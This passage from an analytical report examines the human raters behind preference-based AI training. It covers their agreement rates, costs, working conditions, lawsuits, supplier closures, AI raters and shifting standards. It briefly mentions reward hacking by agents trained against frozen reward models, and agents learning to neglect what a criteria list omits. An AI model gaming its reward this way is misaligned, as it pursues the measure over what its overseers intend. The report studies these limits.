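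The reward models' accuracy was still improving with more labels when collection ended. Budget and schedule, rather than what the model needed, probably limited the number of comparisons. Accuracy depended heavily on how different the two answers were. On Meta's own tests, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 81 percent of pairs they considered significantly different, but on only 55 percent of those they considered nearly equal. As the chatbot improved, raters considered a growing share of pairs nearly equal.

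Researchers building newer collections have put more effort into variety and quality. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair and explain their choice in a sentence or two. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The published pairs represent 121,000 to 202,000 judgments, or about 20 to 30 per rater on average.

Volunteers on *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a website where people compare anonymous models, had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. The total had passed 82 million by June 2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. That is nearly 12 times the 7 million comparisons projected for one agent that learns 10,000 tasks.

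A shared agent with millions of users could therefore get enough votes without paying raters, if its users could judge it as easily as they judge a chatbot. But the site had hosted over 700 million conversations, or more than eight for every vote. This suggests that an agent can't count on users to judge most of what it does, although some of those conversations may not have offered a vote. Public bodies can also organize such voting. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform that collects votes from the public and releases them openly.

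### How often raters agree

Most early projects reported that two raters agreed on just under three quarters of pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72 percent agreement, and *WebGPT* reported 73 percent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of ChatGPT, reported 72.6 percent among the contractors who produced the training data.

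If two raters each make random mistakes with probability e, they agree with probability

e² + (1 − e)²

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent then corresponds to an error rate of about 16 percent, so each comparison provides 0.36 bits of information. This estimate overstates the error rate if some disagreements are differences of opinion.

Asking several people about the same pair gives a more reliable answer but takes more rating time. In the summarization project, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The researchers still usually collected one answer per pair to cover more pairs. This yields more information, according to the formula. At a 16 percent error rate, a majority of three is wrong 7 percent of the time and its answer carries 0.63 bits, while single answers to three different pairs carry 1.07 bits in total.

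Researchers also disagree with the raters they hire. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers and raters agreed only 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Raters chose among four texts, so guessing would have produced 25 percent agreement. Later projects increased agreement by training raters and answering their questions, but the hourly totals above leave out the time this takes.

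*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This score can't be compared with the earlier percentages. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed widely, so the score is high partly because they removed disagreement.

Some disagreement between raters will remain however carefully they work. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within every country differed widely in the values they wanted answers to reflect. Answers from 21 language models covered a much narrower range and matched only 41 percent of the preferences in the survey.

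This narrow range limits what a model can learn from comparisons. If a grieving user would like a religious answer and both answers are secular, the user can't express that by choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking a single model for four answers that represented different values. The share of sets of answers with at least one reflecting traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent. The equivalent for a household robot would be to show a family clearly different ways of doing a chore, then ask which they prefer.

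### Who does the rating

AI companies usually buy human judgments through intermediaries. Scale AI supplied most of the raters for HelpSteer3, and Translated, a translation company, supplied those for the multilingual part. The workers are often freelancers. The privacy group noyb says Outlier, Scale AI's platform, has more than 900,000 contributors (Social Mag, *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d’Outlier*).

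Companies increasingly want experts. HelpSteer3 required a relevant degree for its science part and experience as a software engineer for its coding part. Licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance earn $75 to $200 an hour for such work, according to Dagens PS, and Mercor's chief executive puts demand at three to four times what the company can supply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a higher advertised rate. Other workers describe earning as little as 3 euros an hour.

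The type of work is changing too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on Mercor, says that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. AI companies now pay experts to write detailed criteria for a good answer, so that answers can be checked automatically during training. One worker, who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took several hours.

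An expert could spend five hours writing a list of criteria for a lifelong learner, and a program could then apply it to millions of attempts, so more practice at the same task would take no more human time. Each new kind of task would still need a new list, as in the projection with a fixed amount of human time per task. Like any written reward, the list could also leave out something important, which an agent would then learn to neglect.

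### Working conditions and disputes

Experts can also lose their work without warning. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose AI she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, another worker's client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the workforce.

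These are individual accounts, but other sources describe similar problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and waiting for work. Time pressure could make the labels worse, because a rater who loses pay by thinking too long has a reason to guess on difficult pairs, where careful answers are most needed.

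Several disputes have reached the courts or regulators:

- The law firm Clarkson sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025. Both suits allege that the companies wrongly classified workers as independent contractors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the Surge workers lack the minimum wage, overtime and breaks that employees get, according to the complaint.
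- In April 2026, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers were suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data.
- In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints in Europe about tracking and identity checks on Outlier. Regulators have yet to examine them.

If the workers win the employment cases, rating may become more expensive, because companies would have to pay for overtime and other hours they can now leave unpaid. That would matter more to a company that needed raters permanently than to one that hired them for a few weeks.

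### AI raters and the remaining human work

AI models have taken over much of the simpler rating in research. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model in place of human raters to cut costs, though its stated aim is not to replace human judgment completely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a smaller set of preferences, which then guides a language model as it labels more.

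AI raters are appealing partly because they are consistent. In a test on 300 samples, *TaP* (2025) found that AI raters agreed with each other over 90 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for people. But AI raters can agree because they share a mistake, so their high agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

AI is replacing some human raters while companies hire more experts to rate. If AI handles the easy comparisons, the remaining human work will be slow judgments by highly paid people. A company could then cut the number of human comparisons by 90 percent and save no money. For example, 5,500 short comparisons at $31 an hour cost $155, while 550 ten-minute comparisons at $111 an hour cost about $10,200.

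### Staffing an agent around the clock

A rater also has to be available whenever an agent asks a question, which under the fixed-share projection happens every ten minutes, day and night. Judging one agent's questions takes only 47 hours a year, but keeping one rater on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours, or about five full-time workers. With a single agent, the rater on duty would be idle nearly all the time. In principle, that rater could serve about 180 agents, but only by working without a pause.

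If questions arrive at random and each takes the same time s to answer, queueing theory gives the average wait for one rater as

W = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the share of the time that the rater is busy. For short clips, a rater who is busy 90 percent of the time keeps an agent waiting about 15 seconds. With 20-minute judgments, the average wait is an hour and a half. Halting new work until the rater is busy only half the time cuts it to ten minutes, but then someone has to pay for the idle half. On platforms that pay by the task, the worker may bear that cost.

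The agent can keep practicing while many of its questions wait for answers. The 2017 contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and sometimes they had to wait because the server had run out of clips. The risk of waiting for answers is that the agent changes too much in the meantime. A robot that takes 15 steps a second takes about 9 million in a week. That is more than the 1.2 million steps between human answers in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, but fewer than the 50 million that led to reward hacking with some frozen reward models. Weekly rounds like Meta's might be frequent enough for a robot, but no experiment here has tested that interval.

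Rating could also be interrupted for longer if a rating company lays off its raters or closes. On October 26, 2026, Innodata, an American data company, reportedly dismissed nearly 550 people in India. Business Today's *They logged in for a normal Monday* quotes a termination email that gave the end of a business assignment as the reason. Raters in the Philippines also reported losing their jobs, and Innodata had not confirmed the numbers, according to NDTV's *US AI Company Innodata Cuts Nearly 550 Jobs In India*. Two weeks later, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama, another rating company, was closing.

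If an operator took more than 39 days to replace a supplier of raters, an agent running at 15 steps a second would go more than 50 million steps without feedback. The operator could avoid this risk by pausing the agent's learning until raters returned, or by using two suppliers from the start.

### New raters and changing standards

Raters from a second supplier may apply different standards. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters usually expressed clear preferences, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's multilingual requests were easier, so the answers were closer in quality. If an operator switched suppliers, the agent's reward model could treat a difference in raters' standards as a change in the agent's behavior.

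Five contractors provided about half of the data for *WebGPT*, so losing one of them could noticeably change whose judgment the model learned from. The researchers checked new raters by having them complete about 100 tasks that the researchers had also done. At ten minutes per comparison, that takes about 17 hours per rater. A check of the same size takes under six minutes when raters compare one-second clips.

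New raters can be at least as consistent as the original ones. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI hired a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the original raters did. Both groups were hired for the same project, however, while a lifelong learner's raters might start work decades apart.

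Bad work is hard to detect when there is no correct answer to compare it with. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that raters can legitimately prefer different things, and that the finished model's performance is a late and unreliable sign of how hard any one person worked. Some checks are still possible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came from people who failed attention checks, or had other problems. An operator that lost the same share would have to collect about 18 percent more judgments than it needed.

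Changing the instructions can also change the labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) clarified its instructions, asking raters to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63 to 75 percent. An operator would probably revise its instructions many times over an agent's life, and each revision could improve the new labels but make the old ones inconsistent with them. Having raters rejudge a sample of old pairs would show how much the standard had changed. This would take 33 hours for 100 pairs of ten-minute clips.
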